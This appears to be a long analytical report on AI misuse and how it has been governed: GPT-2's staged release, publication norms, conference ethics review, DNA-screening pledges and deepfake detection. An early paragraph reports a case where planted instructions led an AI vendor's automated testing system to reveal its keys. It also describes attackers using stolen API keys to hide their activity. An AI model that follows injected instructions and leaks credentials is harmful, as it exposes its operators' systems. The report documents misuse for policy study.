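The forecast that attacks would become harder to trace was partly right. Skill used to be a clue that a state was responsible, but Anthropic says it no longer is. Hackers who use stolen access to a model also make their activity look like that of the legitimate customer. But an attacker who relies on a company's model gives that company a written record of his plans. Three Iranian state-aligned propaganda operators used foreign phone numbers and software that disguised their location, yet repeatedly told Claude where they were and which institutions they worked for. The 2018 report did predict that AI would help police and security services track attackers, but through tools such as face recognition and social network analysis.

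### What has not happened, and what the authors missed

The report's forecasts of physical attacks have the least support. There seems to be no public record of an assassination like the one in the report's cleaning robot scenario, or of terrorists using a swarm of drones with face recognition to pick out victims. AI companies would be unlikely to see such an attack unless someone asked a chatbot for help with it. The Red Cross says armies have used autonomous weapons, but the authors were at least as worried about small groups and individuals.

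Most of the digital examples in the 2018 report were programs that researchers had built for one kind of attack. The authors did not foresee how much criminals would benefit from the chatbots and programming assistants that everyone else uses, or that criminals would steal the keys that let a company's software use a commercial AI model. A thief can resell a key or use it to run attacks, and the victim pays the bill.

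Attackers have also targeted AI companies' suppliers. One Russian-speaking criminal planted instructions in material that an AI vendor's automated testing system would read, and the system revealed its keys. He then tried similar techniques on about 30 AI companies in roughly four days, but failed to reach the unreleased Claude model he was after. In the 2018 report, Brundage and colleagues correctly predicted that attackers would exploit weaknesses peculiar to AI, although their examples were doctored images and corrupted training data.

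Two other omissions are more surprising. None of the scenarios involved using AI to develop a biological weapon, even though someone from a biorisk organisation attended the workshop. By 2026 Anthropic was counting biological misuse among seven areas of harm. The authors also discussed pornographic deepfakes, which had begun to spread in late 2017, mainly as a threat to trust in video, and paid little attention to the harm to the people depicted. That harm became one of the main objections to the technology.

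### Did anyone follow the recommendations?

Hundreds of news outlets covered the report. Rory Stewart, then a British justice minister, and Tom Dietterich, a former president of the AAAI, praised it. It is much harder to show that anyone acted differently as a result.

The clearest link is through people. Three of the 26 authors worked at OpenAI, which held back the full version of its text-generating model GPT-2 in February 2019, a year after they had proposed assessing risks before publication. One of the three, Dario Amodei, had also attended the workshop and now runs Anthropic, whose misuse reports provide much of the evidence above. The discussions very likely had some influence on these people. But they were invited because they already cared about the subject, and they might have made the same choices without the workshop.

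Other developments match the recommendations but have no documented connection to them. The 2026 international AI safety report is the kind of collaboration with governments that the 2018 report recommended, though the success of ChatGPT would probably have drawn governments to the subject anyway. Anthropic followed the advice to borrow from computer security when it sorted its 832 banned accounts using MITRE ATT&CK, a standard list of hackers' techniques, but any company with a security team might have done the same. The advice to involve civil society also proved sound, since Anthropic discovered the Central African radio operation through a tip from All Eyes on Wagner, a project that investigates Russian influence.

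Central access is now the normal way to sell the most powerful American models. It was already becoming common for simpler AI services in 2018, as the report noted, and companies have a commercial reason to charge for access and keep the model to themselves. The recommendation therefore probably deserves little credit for the practice, but it was right about the benefit. Because Anthropic controls access to Claude, it could find some of these operations through its own monitoring and, after the tip about the radio operation, investigate and close the account. Central access works less well when keys are stolen. The French-speaking activist ran a month-long campaign entirely on other people's keys, mixing the attacks with the owners' ordinary traffic.

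## Does holding back models or papers reduce misuse?

Central access requires a developer to keep its trained model to itself, which was unusual in language research until 2019. On 14 February that year, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a text-writing model, and initially withheld the full version because it feared misuse. This was an early public trial of the pre-publication checks that the 2018 report had proposed. OpenAI released GPT-2 in four sizes over nine months, while outside researchers tested it and other groups built copies, so there is unusually good evidence about the effects of the delay.

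### What OpenAI withheld

OpenAI trained GPT-2, a model with 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts as it learns), to predict the next word in text from 8 million web pages. Given a sentence or two, it could continue for several paragraphs in the same style. According to OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019), it produced reasonable text about half the time on subjects that were common on the web, such as Brexit or Miley Cyrus. It could do badly on technical subjects, and it sometimes wrote about fires burning under water.

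OpenAI withheld the full GPT-2 model, its training data and its training code because it worried that people would use the model to write misleading news, impersonate others online, fill social media with abusive or fake posts, and automate spam and phishing. It released a technical paper, a much smaller version of the model and the code for generating text with it. OpenAI knew that some researchers could reproduce the work, but thought its approach would limit how many did so at first and give the field time to discuss it. It called the decision an experiment and said "we are not sure that it is the right decision today".

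In February 2019, OpenAI had no schedule for releasing the larger versions of GPT-2, only a promise to discuss its strategy again in six months. In May it adopted staged release, publishing larger versions one at a time and watching what happened after each. It also began sharing the biggest versions privately with partners who studied AI and security. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage et al., 2019), OpenAI's full account of the episode, gives the dates and sizes.

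| Release in 2019 | Parameters | What OpenAI knew or believed by then |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | Some researchers could reproduce the full model |
| May | 355 million | Many groups could already train a model of similar ability |
| August | 774 million | More than five groups had replicated GPT-2 |
| November | 1.5 billion | Readers found the full model's text only slightly more credible than the August model's |

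### What the tests found

Researchers at Cornell University studied whether people believed GPT-2's writing. In one group of readers, 72% judged its news articles credible, compared with 83% for real *New York Times* articles. A person had picked out the better GPT-2 samples, as a disinformation team would, so the result reflects both the model's writing and human selection.

A later Cornell survey gave each version of GPT-2 a credibility score out of ten. The 355-million-parameter model scored 6.07, the 774-million one 6.72 and the full model 6.91. OpenAI said the small difference between the last two made it more inclined to release the full model. That was reasonable, but by the same scores the August release of the 774-million model had mattered more, because it raised the credibility of the text anyone could generate by 0.65 points, compared with 0.19 for the full model's release in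 November.

Researchers at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies tested extremist uses of GPT-2 by fine-tuning it, which means continuing its training on a smaller set of chosen texts. The resulting models could produce propaganda for white supremacy, Marxism, jihadist Islamism and anarchism. This showed that extremists could use GPT-2, but not that any of them wanted to or that the propaganda would persuade readers.

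OpenAI also built a program that detected about 95% of the full model's writing. In August OpenAI had said that a system in real use would probably need to be 99.9% to 99.99% accurate. Accuracy matters this much because people write most text. Suppose a website receives a million posts a day and software wrote 10,000 of them. A detector that is right 95% of the time about both kinds of post would catch 9,500 of the fakes but wrongly flag 49,500 genuine posts. At 99.9% accuracy it would wrongly flag 990. Fine-tuning the model or increasing its size made detection harder. OpenAI released the detector while admitting that this would help people who wanted to evade it.

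In November OpenAI reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far". It had seen some discussion of using GPT-2 for spam and phishing, but no code, instructions or actual cases. GPT-2 may have been too unreliable to be useful to criminals, as OpenAI suggested when it said that misuse would become more likely as such models improved. The delay may also have deterred people, or someone may have misused the model where OpenAI could not see, as the company acknowledged. The evidence is not enough to show which explanation is right, but the first seems the most likely, because misuse did not visibly surge after August, when a version nearly as convincing as the full one was free to download.

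### The copies

The day after the announcement, Jeremy Howard of fast.ai, an organisation that teaches machine learning, published *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2* (Howard, 2019). He estimated that someone could train the model in a month by renting 80 specialised chips for about $50,000, or perhaps twice that after trial and error. Buying eight chips instead would lower the cost to roughly $20,000 but take ten months. He expected a successful copy to take at least a couple of months.

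Some people who could build a copy of GPT-2 held back. One student trained a model of the same size but chose not to publish it. It performed significantly worse than GPT-2, as he explains in *Addendum*. Hugging Face, a company that distributes AI models, chose not to release a large version of a conversational system based on GPT-2. The Israeli company AI21 Labs published only a 345-million-parameter version of its own text generator. Researchers at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI built Grover to generate fake news for study. They first gave its largest version only to researchers who asked, then published it several months later.

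The first full-size copy open to everyone came from Brown University, between OpenAI's August and November releases. Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues say in *OpenGPT-2* that two master's students with no experience of language modelling could reproduce many of OpenAI's results. Google supplied the computing time, which was worth about $50,000, almost exactly Howard's lower estimate. The students adapted Grover's published code, so its release made it easier to reproduce the model OpenAI was withholding.

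They released their model, arguing that withholding it protected nobody because so many people could build one. They also thought such models were the best tools for spotting machine-written text. By November other developers had released larger models too. OpenAI said it finished its staged release mainly to give the field a complete test case, and it is hard to see how holding back the last version could still have prevented any misuse.

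Still, the delay led several laboratories to adopt staged or partial release during 2019, and it gave OpenAI and its partners time to run their tests. Of the four levels of effect, the episode reached working practice at a handful of organisations. There is no sign that it reduced misuse, though little misuse of text generators was visible at the time.

### Hype or rehearsal?

AI researchers disagreed from the start about OpenAI's decision to hold back GPT-2. MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019) reported that some thought it a sensible precaution and others a publicity stunt. The researcher Zachary Lipton, quoted in IEEE Spectrum, thought the most remarkable thing about the controversy was how unremarkable the technology was. GPT-2 was mostly a larger version of a model that OpenAI had published the year before. The Next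 Web complained that headlines described an AI too dangerous to release when they should have described an improved text generator.

OpenAI had encouraged this attention by showing the model to selected journalists before the announcement. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group that had contributed to the 2018 report, objected that the company let journalists try the full model while academics could not. OpenAI had published a list of possible dangers without a proper risk assessment, and nobody outside the company could check it. The criticism was fair in February. By November, the partnerships and the long report on social impacts had answered much of it, though OpenAI chose the partners.

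EFF was more worried about the precedent. Few organisations could afford to train the largest models, and private laboratories already had commercial reasons for secrecy. The custom of publishing everything put some pressure on them to share, and EFF feared they would stop sharing once a respected laboratory had cited safety as a reason not to publish.

Hugh Zhang (2019), in *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model*, argued that secrecy suits only some kinds of technology. Knowing about nuclear bombs doesn't protect people from them, so governments have to restrict the materials. But a faked photograph is much less likely to deceive people who have heard of Photoshop. Zhang therefore wanted people to know as much as possible about what text generators could do. He also doubted that GPT-2 was dangerous yet, noting that the unicorns in a story OpenAI had showcased had one horn in one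 sentence and four in the next. He accepted that a short delay might be wise for more deceptive tools, as long as the developer committed to a release date.

Zhang's comparison with Photoshop has a weakness. A cautious reader can ignore a suspicious photograph, but someone who stops trusting reviews, comments and emails will also ignore honest ones. The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model*, a reply to Zhang, added that fake media had never been so easy to make and that people had never depended so much on social media for the truth.

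The best defence of OpenAI's decision to withhold the full GPT-2 model was that, even if GPT-2 was harmless, later models might not be. The field needed to learn how to delay a release, whom to consult and what to measure, and it was better to learn this on a model where mistakes would do little harm. OpenAI used this argument itself. But if a laboratory warns about a model that turns out to be harmless, people may take its next warning less seriously. Howard also noted that the hardest part of developing a technology is often showing that it is possible. On that view, OpenAI gave potential copyists the most useful information when it announced GPT-2, and the publicity over its refusal to release the full model drew their attention to it.

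Howard thought release would bring misuse sooner, while withholding would leave the public with fewer defences and less understanding, and he did not decide between them. The $100,000 cost he estimated adds to the second problem, because a state planning to interfere in an election can easily afford it, but the volunteers who might expose the interference usually can't.

### When does publishing help the attacker more?

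Both sides in the GPT-2 debate compared releasing AI models to disclosing security flaws in software. OpenAI described its decision as "responsible disclosure", a practice the 2018 report had discussed. The Brown students and the Grover team used arguments for disclosing flaws to justify releasing models. Shevlane and Dafoe argued in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020) that all of them relied too much on this comparison.

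Their framework starts from the fact that a publication can help attackers and defenders by different amounts. How much it helps attackers depends on whether they would have found the knowledge anyway and whether they are skilled enough to use it. Those who gain most can apply a result but could not have discovered it. The gain also depends on what the researchers publish. A new idea mainly helps experts, code helps the less skilled, and a trained model helps anyone who couldn't afford to train one.

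How much publication helps defenders depends on whether they already knew about the problem, how many people will then work on a solution, whether an effective solution exists, and how hard it is to get people to adopt it. A flaw in a website is easy to fix because the owner changes one copy of the code and every visitor is protected. But when a researcher showed in 2003 how to work out a building's master key from one ordinary key, the locks had to be replaced one building at a time.

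An invented example applies these questions to a software flaw. Suppose a criminal gang has found a flaw in a program that runs on a million computers and is breaking into 5,000 of them a month. If nobody else finds the flaw, the gang will break into 60,000 computers in a year. Now suppose a researcher also finds it, tells the manufacturer, waits a month for a patch, and then publishes the details. The gang breaks into 5,000 computers in that month. Copycats then break into 30,000 more whose owners are slow to update, but after that nearly every machine has the patch. The total is 35,000, so publishing prevented 25,000 break-ins.

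The result depends on whether the gang already knew about the flaw. If no criminal had known, publishing the details would have caused 30,000 break-ins and prevented none that year. Shevlane and Dafoe think attackers would often have found a software flaw on their own, since flaws are plentiful and easier to discover than new scientific results. Patches are also usually quick to write and often install automatically. These conditions make a reasonable case for publishing flaws after a short delay.

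Now suppose that ten groups are each using a text generator to post 1,000 fake reviews a day on a shopping site that cannot detect them. A laboratory then publishes a good model, and 40 more groups that could never have trained their own join in, bringing the total to 50,000 fake reviews a day. The site can use the published model to build a detector, but the detector must catch more than 80% of the fakes to leave the site better off than before. If publication brings the number of groups to 250, it must catch more than 96%.

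OpenAI's 95% detector would pass the first of these tests easily and narrowly fail the second. But it would do worse in practice, because the groups can also use the detector. When the Grover team ran its fake articles through its own detector and kept only the ones it missed, these were harder to catch, unless the team retrained the detector on many of them. A site would also have to pay to run the detector and deal with the honest customers whose reviews it deleted. Unlike a software flaw, fake text can't be permanently fixed with a patch.

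Defenders may not need the publication either, because large platforms such as Facebook employ many AI researchers who could probably build their own model to train a detector on. In that case, publication adds 40 groups of attackers and helps the defenders little. Some attacks are even harder to counter. In 2019, criminals imitated a chief executive's voice over the telephone. This worked because people recognise one another by voice, which they would not want to stop doing.

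Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would increase misuse in "a significant fraction of cases", and more often than in computer security. Their framework lists the quantities to estimate, but real numbers for most of them are not available. They also set aside other benefits of publishing, such as faster science and letting outsiders see what laboratories are doing, so a paper that slightly increases misuse could still be worth publishing.

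The most debatable part of the framework is its response to researchers' common argument that somebody else will soon publish the same thing. Shevlane and Dafoe told researchers to ignore this argument and ask what decision they would want the whole field to make. This prevents ten laboratories from each publishing because the other nine would, but it is less helpful to a laboratory that knows the others will publish whatever it does. OpenAI was close to that position by the autumn of 2019.

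### Who should decide?

If the answer depends on such details, someone has to work it out case by case. *The tension between openness and prudence in responsible AI research* (Whittlestone and Ovadya, 2019) begins with the Montréal Declaration, a 2018 set of AI principles. Under these principles, research should remain open to all, but it is also prudent to restrict access when misuse is likely to endanger public health or safety, so a researcher with a dangerous result cannot fully satisfy both.

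Whittlestone and Ovadya thought that most people in the dispute valued both openness and prudence but disagreed about facts, including how likely misuse was, how much power secrecy would give to a few rich laboratories, and whether holding something back would work. Some also expected much more dangerous systems soon, so they thought it worthwhile to practise restraint early, while others thought such systems were a long way off.

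Researchers have many choices between publishing everything and publishing nothing. They can vary what they release, when they release it and who receives it. OpenAI varied all three with GPT-2 by publishing a small model before a large one, spacing out the releases and giving partners early access. Google had already said that it reviewed research for possible abuse before sharing it.

They also wanted established procedures for these decisions, partly so that a laboratory could not use the risk of misuse as an excuse for withholding its work. Biology has specialist bodies that classify how dangerous microorganisms are, and boards review medical experiments before they begin. AI researchers had no equivalent in 2019. An early review would also be harder in AI, because much of the research aims at general abilities, and nobody knows at the outset what people will use them for.

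The Partnership on AI, an industry-backed coalition, had been working on the question with OpenAI since 2019. In 2021 it published *Managing the Risks of AI Research*, which makes six recommendations. Individual researchers should disclose more about their work in their papers and make it normal to discuss the consequences. Laboratory heads should review possible consequences earlier in a project and praise staff who spot harmful ones. Conferences and journals should ask reviewers to consider consequences and set up a separate process for papers that raise serious concerns. The first recommendation resembles the impact statements that one large conference introduced in 2020.

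None of the six recommendations tells a researcher when to hold something back. This may have made them easier for a coalition of companies, universities and campaign groups to accept, and it suits a question whose answer varies so much. But a laboratory could follow all of them and still publish a model that proved very useful to criminals. The recommendations were also voluntary, and the companies with the strongest models were by then choosing a different arrangement.

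### From delay to permanent control

In June 2020 OpenAI launched GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters, more than 100 times as many as GPT-2. OpenAI had released GPT-2 in stages, but it kept central control of GPT-3 and let approved customers use it through an interface. It said that this would make it easier to respond to misuse, and that selling access would help pay for its research.

Staged release had only delayed OpenAI's loss of control over GPT-2. The interface let the company keep control of its model and monitor customers directly, whereas with GPT-2 it could only search public forums for signs of misuse.

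This was also close to what EFF had warned about, because outside researchers could mostly study the strongest American models only on the companies' terms. The GPT-2 decision probably didn't cause this, since companies had commercial reasons to keep access central, but it did let them present a commercial decision as a cautious one. This is why Whittlestone and Ovadya had wanted someone other than the laboratory to be involved.

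### Cyber capabilities in 2026

By 2026 the leading companies had begun to restrict access even among their own customers. Anthropic gave only selected users access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model with strong hacking abilities. In September OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra's cyber capabilities "Critical", the higher of two danger levels in its safety rules. Axios reported that only a small group of testers would get the full capabilities. The public version refuses advanced cyber requests, and OpenAI planned to widen access in steps. This is staged release again, but the stages now depend on who the user is instead of the size of the model.

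By Shevlane and Dafoe's questions, the case for holding back a model that finds software flaws is stronger than it was for GPT-2, because defenders can fix the flaws it finds. If the people who maintain widely used software have the model first, they can find and patch flaws before criminals have an equally good tool. EFF complained in 2019 that fake news had no manufacturer to warn and no repair to wait for. Software has both, so the comparison with responsible disclosure fits much better.

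How much time defenders have depends largely on how quickly open-weight models catch up. Epoch AI, a research institute that measures AI progress, estimated in 2026 that these models trail the best closed ones by about four months. Once an open-weight model matches Mythos Preview at hacking, Anthropic's limits on access achieve little, because users can remove the open model's refusals by further training. But the estimate is an average for general ability, and an open model that matches closed ones in mathematics may be behind or ahead of them at breaking into networks. Restricting access may also lengthen the gap a little, since rival developers cannot train their models on the answers of a model they cannot use.

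Four months is enough time for a software company to fix many flaws if it starts at once, but it is much less useful to a hospital that runs old equipment whose manufacturer no longer issues updates. Publishing the patch can even make things worse for the hospital, because attackers can compare the old and new versions of the program to find the flaw. The choice of early users therefore matters a great deal. A large software company can protect millions of customers by fixing its own product, but a short list of approved users can easily leave out small firms and poorer countries, which the 2018 report had already predicted would get good defences last.

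The delay also lasts only as long as the company's security keeps out unapproved users. A thief who obtained an approved user's key could use the strongest capabilities from the first day of the four months.

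## Have research communities' own ethics rules changed research?

OpenAI could hold GPT-2 back because it owned the model. A research community's power comes instead from deciding whose papers to publish. In AI, the most sought-after places to publish are conferences, and careers depend on getting into them. One of the largest, the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS), has tried since 2020 to make authors think about the harm their work could do, including through deliberate misuse.

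Suppose a student submits a paper about a program that can copy anyone's voice from three seconds of sound. The conference can first require her to say how people might misuse it. A technical reviewer who is worried can tick a box, called an ethics flag, that sends the paper to ethics reviewers, some from outside computer science. They might ask her to write about telephone fraud or to keep the trained model private. The program chairs, who select the papers, can then accept the paper, accept it on condition that she makes the changes, or reject it.

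A rejection would hurt the student but might not hinder a fraudster, because AI researchers often post their papers and code online before a conference decides whether to accept them.

### The impact statements of 2020

For its 2020 conference, NeurIPS required every paper to include a section on the work's "broader impact", good and bad. The organisers wanted researchers to consider "potential nefarious uses", according to *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements* (2021). It was less clear what would happen to authors who wrote a poor statement. *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements* (Nanayakkara, Hullman and Diakopoulos, 2021) notes that the call for papers said the conference might reject a submission on ethical grounds, while its FAQ said it would not reject one solely because of the statement.

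Most authors complied, but their statements were short. Ashurst, Hine and colleagues (2021), in *AI Ethics Statements*, collected the statements from all 1,898 accepted papers. The statements averaged 169 words, and about 10% of papers effectively opted out, for instance by stating "not applicable", which the rules allowed. They also cite a small survey in which the vast majority of researchers had spent less than two hours on the statement.

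The best figures on how often authors named misuse are indirect. Nanayakkara and colleagues read a random sample of 300 statements and found that misuse by a "malicious actor" was a recurring theme. In that sample, 18 papers (6%) discussed effects on the media, mainly through misinformation and deepfakes, and 58 (19%) discussed privacy, though some of these described benefits, such as keeping personal data on the user's own device. Ashurst and colleagues counted words in all the statements and found "malicious" 113 times, against 403 for "privacy", so at most 113 papers, or 6%, used the word "malicious". The share that raised misuse is probably higher, since an author can describe fraud or surveillance without calling it malicious, but it looks like a minority.

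Naming a danger also took little effort. One paper on reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error, warned that any such method "runs the risk of being applied to military activities". The warning is true but gives nobody anything to act on. Another team argued that its method only improved on existing ones and so was unlikely to help people misuse technology that anyone could already get. Shevlane and Dafoe told researchers to ignore a similar argument because nearly every author can make it.

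The longest statement, at 4,337 words, was in OpenAI's GPT-3 paper. It discussed misuse in detail, and the paper credited particular people with the threat analysis. But OpenAI had published its long report on GPT-2 the year before, so it would probably have written much of this anyway.

Most authors followed the written rule requiring statements, which added an hour or two of work per paper. The rule may have influenced what some of them worked on next, but we can't tell from the statements, because authors wrote them when the research was largely finished.

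### The checklist and the code of ethics

NeurIPS dropped the compulsory section after one year. The chairs of the 2021 conference said that authors wanted more guidance and flexibility, and they introduced a general checklist on good research practice, including a question about whether the authors had discussed any potential negative effects on society. The change also gave authors a reason to write less about harm, because such discussion now counted towards the page limit, unlike the 2020 statement. The conference allowed an extra page to compensate, but as Ashurst and colleagues note, authors could use it for something else.

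NeurIPS followed with a draft code of ethics in 2022 and a final version in 2023. The code is much more specific than the Asilomar principle that called developers "stakeholders" in the misuse of their work. Under the conference's handbook (NeurIPS, 2026), authors should say whether their approach could help with theft, fraud, harassment or impersonating public figures. They should release models with a high risk of misuse only with safeguards, such as requiring users to agree to a code of conduct. The conference refuses research "whose primary goal is to increase the lethality of weapons systems". Penalties can include withdrawing a published paper and informing the author's employer. The checklist is still compulsory, but a separate section on impact is not.

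Most of the code's rules are hard to break because authors are only asked to "consider" a danger or "communicate" about it. The rule on weapons is firmer, but the words "primary goal" leave a gap like the one in Google's old weapons clause.

The conference also seldom uses its power to reject papers on ethical grounds. NeurIPS (2026) told prospective ethics reviewers that the process is not punitive and that they only advise the program committee, which may in rare cases reject a paper that has "grossly violated" the code. In past cases, the conference invited authors to revise and resubmit their papers.

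### How many papers did ethics review stop?

In 2020, NeurIPS sent ethics advisers 13 papers that already had strong technical reviews. It rejected four and accepted seven on condition that the authors revised the impact statement or removed problematic data. From 2021, flagged papers went to ethics reviewers regardless of their chance of acceptance. *A Retrospective on the NeurIPS 2021 Ethics Review Process* (Bengio, Raji and colleagues, 2021) reports eight conditional acceptances that year, all of which became final, and one rejection on ethical grounds in the main track. *Reflections on the NeurIPS 2022 Ethics Review Process* (Luccioni, Raji and colleagues, 2022) reports that in 2022 the ethics chairs thought the problems with four papers in the separate datasets track were serious enough to recommend rejection or conditional acceptance.

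Other conferences also stopped few papers. In 2021, NAACL, a language technology conference, sent 143 of its 1,797 main-track submissions to an ethics committee (NAACL, 2021). *Takeaways @ NAACL 2021* (Hakkani-Tur, Zettlemoyer and Rumshisky, 2021) reports that the conference conditionally accepted seven papers and eventually rejected one of them.

These totals cover every kind of ethical problem, including consent and copyright. The category nearest to misuse on the NeurIPS form is "inappropriate potential applications and impact". ICML, another large AI conference, still had the same category on its 2026 form, which *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (2026) reproduces. The table gives the NeurIPS main-track figures from Bengio and colleagues for 2021 and from NeurIPS (2023) for the two later years. (The 2022 chairs had earlier given a higher count of flagged papers, 419.)

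| Year | Papers submitted | Flagged for any ethical concern | Flagged over applications and impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 9,122 | 265 | 52 |
| 2022 | 10,411 | 362 | 47 |
| 2023 | 12,345 | 395 | 76 |

In 2023 reviewers raised this concern about roughly one paper in 160. Few authors may be doing worrying work, but reviewers were too inconsistent for us to conclude much from the figure. In 2021 the conference gave 882 papers to two separate committees. One committee's reviewers flagged 23 papers and the other's flagged 22, but only three papers were on both lists. Late in the process the organisers searched for keywords and found papers on generating faces and voices that reviewers had missed. Whether the student with the voice-copying program faced an ethics review would have depended largely on who happened to read her paper.

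When ethics reviewers found a problem, they often asked only for more discussion of it. In other cases they asked authors to restrict distribution of data or code, or to run more experiments. These requests were more likely to make misuse harder, but Bengio and colleagues don't say how many authors complied.

### What authors did after a flag

A conference can require changes to a paper it accepts conditionally, but loses that power if it rejects the paper. *Governing AI Research Through Peer Review* (Nishi, Laprevotte and colleagues, 2026) examines what happened to papers after rejection at ICLR, a large AI conference that publishes its reviews along with the papers it rejects. Reviewers flagged 2,498 submissions from 2022 to 2026, and 1,857 of these were rejected or withdrawn. The researchers found later public versions of 446 of them and compared each with the original submission by hand.

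Of the 446 cases, 217 showed no change related to the concern. In another 153, the authors mainly changed how they wrote about it. In the remaining 76 (17%), they changed their methods or procedures, for example by adding safety tests, obtaining consent or restricting access to data.

The 17% is a rough measure of the flags' effect. It may be too low, because it leaves out authors who abandoned a project after a flag. Some flags are also mistaken, and authors can reasonably ignore those. At NeurIPS in 2021, both reviewers found no ethical issue in about 35% of the papers that had two ethics reviews. The 17% may also be too high, because authors revise papers for many reasons and the study had no comparison group of unflagged papers. It also does not show how authors responded to concerns about misuse in particular.

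Nishi and colleagues read 25 review histories in full and found that authors often made partial concessions while reviewers could still raise their scores, then left those concessions out of the next version of the paper. They also interviewed three authors. One called review "an editorial process" and another compared it to a coin flip. Three authors can't represent thousands, but these views are understandable, because by the time a reviewer objects to a dataset, the authors have usually collected it and run most of their experiments.

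Nishi and colleagues therefore recommend an ethics submission before the full paper and a rule that authors who resubmit must confidentially disclose earlier flags.

Luccioni and colleagues wrote in 2022 that Microsoft, DeepMind and Stanford had set up ethics reviews for approving projects and had cited the NeurIPS process as one reason. If NeurIPS did prompt these reviews, that may have mattered more than the flags, because an employer, unlike a conference, can change a project before the work is done. But the claim comes from people who ran the NeurIPS process, and all three institutions had other reasons to worry about ethics by then.

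### Would researchers accept an earlier review?

For *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), Baobao Zhang and colleagues surveyed 524 machine-learning researchers, asking them about pre-publication review of work with some chance of adverse effects. They defined this review as a discussion of at least an hour that included the lead and senior authors and could change a real decision, such as whether to publish part of the research. A strong majority thought that institutions should conduct such reviews.

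This agreement is striking because just under half of the researchers in the small survey about impact statements had spent less than an hour on theirs. It is easier to agree that institutions should hold such discussions than to hold one about your own paper the week before a deadline. The agreement therefore shows support for a written rule, but not that researchers were following it. Baldwin and colleagues' 2024 survey covered ethics principles in general, so it doesn't settle whether researchers have adopted the practice since.

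### Computer security's older customs

Computer security researchers have dealt with dual use for longer, since much of their work is finding ways to break into systems. In *Reflection, Education, Consistency*, Hantke, Mrowczynski and colleagues (2026) studied four leading security conferences by analysing 99 calls for papers and interviewing 20 people. Ten of the interviewees were senior researchers, most of whom had chaired program or ethics committees.

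USENIX Security was the first of the four main security conferences to mention ethics in its call for papers, with one sentence in 2013, and the others followed by 2017. Research ethics committees began to appear in 2022, partly in response to a scandal over researchers who had deliberately submitted flawed code to the Linux operating system. As at NeurIPS, these committees can only recommend rejection, and the program chairs decide.

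Responsible disclosure of software flaws is better established than a duty to reflect on misuse, and easier to enforce. The interviewees said their community had the most experience with disclosure, and that senior members of a research group often help newcomers with it. Reviewers can ask whether the authors told the manufacturer, and authors who forgot can often do so while the conference is still considering the paper. The student with the voice-copying program, however, has no manufacturer to tell. Even in security the custom has exceptions, because some companies have broken agreements about when to publish.

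When USENIX Security went further and required an ethics section in every paper for 2025, the results were more like those of the NeurIPS statements. The first round had a rejection rate of over 20%, mainly because of missing sections. More than half of the interviewees said that writing the section helped them reflect, and one had thought more about ethics than for any other conference. But two junior researchers admitted to copying text from other papers or having a language model write it. People who agree to an interview about ethics probably care about it more than most, so minimal compliance may be more common than the interviews suggest. Ethics decisions also vary between conferences, and one interviewee had seen a paper rejected on ethical grounds at one of the four and accepted at another.

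Researchers who study AI systems that hack by themselves have been much more consistent about preventing accidents in the laboratory than about what might happen after publication. *Recognition Without Mitigation* (2025) examined papers on such systems and found that in 91% of them the researchers protected their own laboratory environment. Only 57% acknowledged that the work was dual-use, and 15% reported concrete countermeasures against misuse. Half of the papers released their source code or prompts, which can be the right choice because defenders can use them to test their own networks.

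### A promise about buying DNA

Scientists who use AI to design proteins have tried to restrict the later step of physically making the proteins. In March 2024 they published voluntary commitments, which more than 90 people had signed at the launch. The most concrete is to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen their orders. To make a protein designed on a computer, a laboratory usually orders DNA that encodes it. Screening means comparing the order with the DNA of known toxins and dangerous microbes and checking who is buying.

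A promise to buy DNA only from suppliers that screen orders is easier to verify than a promise to consider misuse, because a laboratory's invoices show where it bought its DNA. But the commitments have no legal force and provide for no inspections, and there seems to be no published check on whether signatories have kept them. Many large suppliers were already screening before 2024, so most signatories could probably keep the promise without changing supplier. Public evidence shows that researchers signed the commitments, but not whether signing changed how they work.

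The protein designers' pledge to buy only from suppliers that screen orders could still reduce misuse indirectly. Someone who wants to make a toxin will not sign, and can look for a supplier that doesn't screen. But if enough honest laboratories refuse to buy from such suppliers, fewer of them will stay in business. Protein designers cannot withhold research money, as the US government could in the 1970s, so the effect depends on how much of the market they and their colleagues make up.

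## Have detection tools, licences and content labels reduced deepfake abuse?

AI developers have tried to limit misuse with programs that detect fakes, labels that record a picture's origin, and licences that forbid harmful uses. Deepfakes are a hard case for these measures because someone who wants a fake nude of a classmate needs only a photograph and a website, or free software on a home computer. A DNA supplier, by contrast, can check an order before filling it. *Limits and Possibilities for "Ethical AI" in Open Source* (Widder, Nafus and colleagues, 2022) cites a 2019 study which found that 96% of deepfakes online were non-consensual pornography.

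Detectors and labels help viewers recognise fake images and videos. This can protect an accountant who receives a fake video of her boss ordering an urgent payment. It does much less for a woman whose colleagues are passing round a fake nude of her, because they may well already know it is fake.

### Detecting fakes

Facebook organised the Deepfake Detection Challenge in 2019 and 2020 to test how well software could detect swapped faces in videos. Earlier collections of fake videos were small, and many showed people who had never agreed to appear in them. *The DeepFake Detection Challenge (DFDC) Dataset* (Dolhansky, Bitton and colleagues, 2020) reports that Facebook paid 3,426 actors who agreed to have their faces altered, filmed them indoors and outdoors without professional lighting, and made more than 100,000 fake clips with several face-swapping methods.

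The 2,114 teams trained their detectors on these clips. Facebook then tested the detectors on 10,000 clips that no team had seen, half of them fake. Half of the 10,000 came from the internet, and some had extra distortions, such as a filter that puts a dog's nose on the speaker. Facebook announced that the winning entry was right about 65% of the time, where guessing would score 50%. The best entry had scored about 83% on an easier test set that contained only the actors' videos.

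The results on the internet clips alone give a better idea of how the detectors would do in real use. The best models had a ROC-AUC of 0.734, meaning they rated a random fake as more suspicious than a random genuine video about 73% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. About 40% of all submissions did worse on the hidden set than a program that gave every video a 50% chance of being fake.

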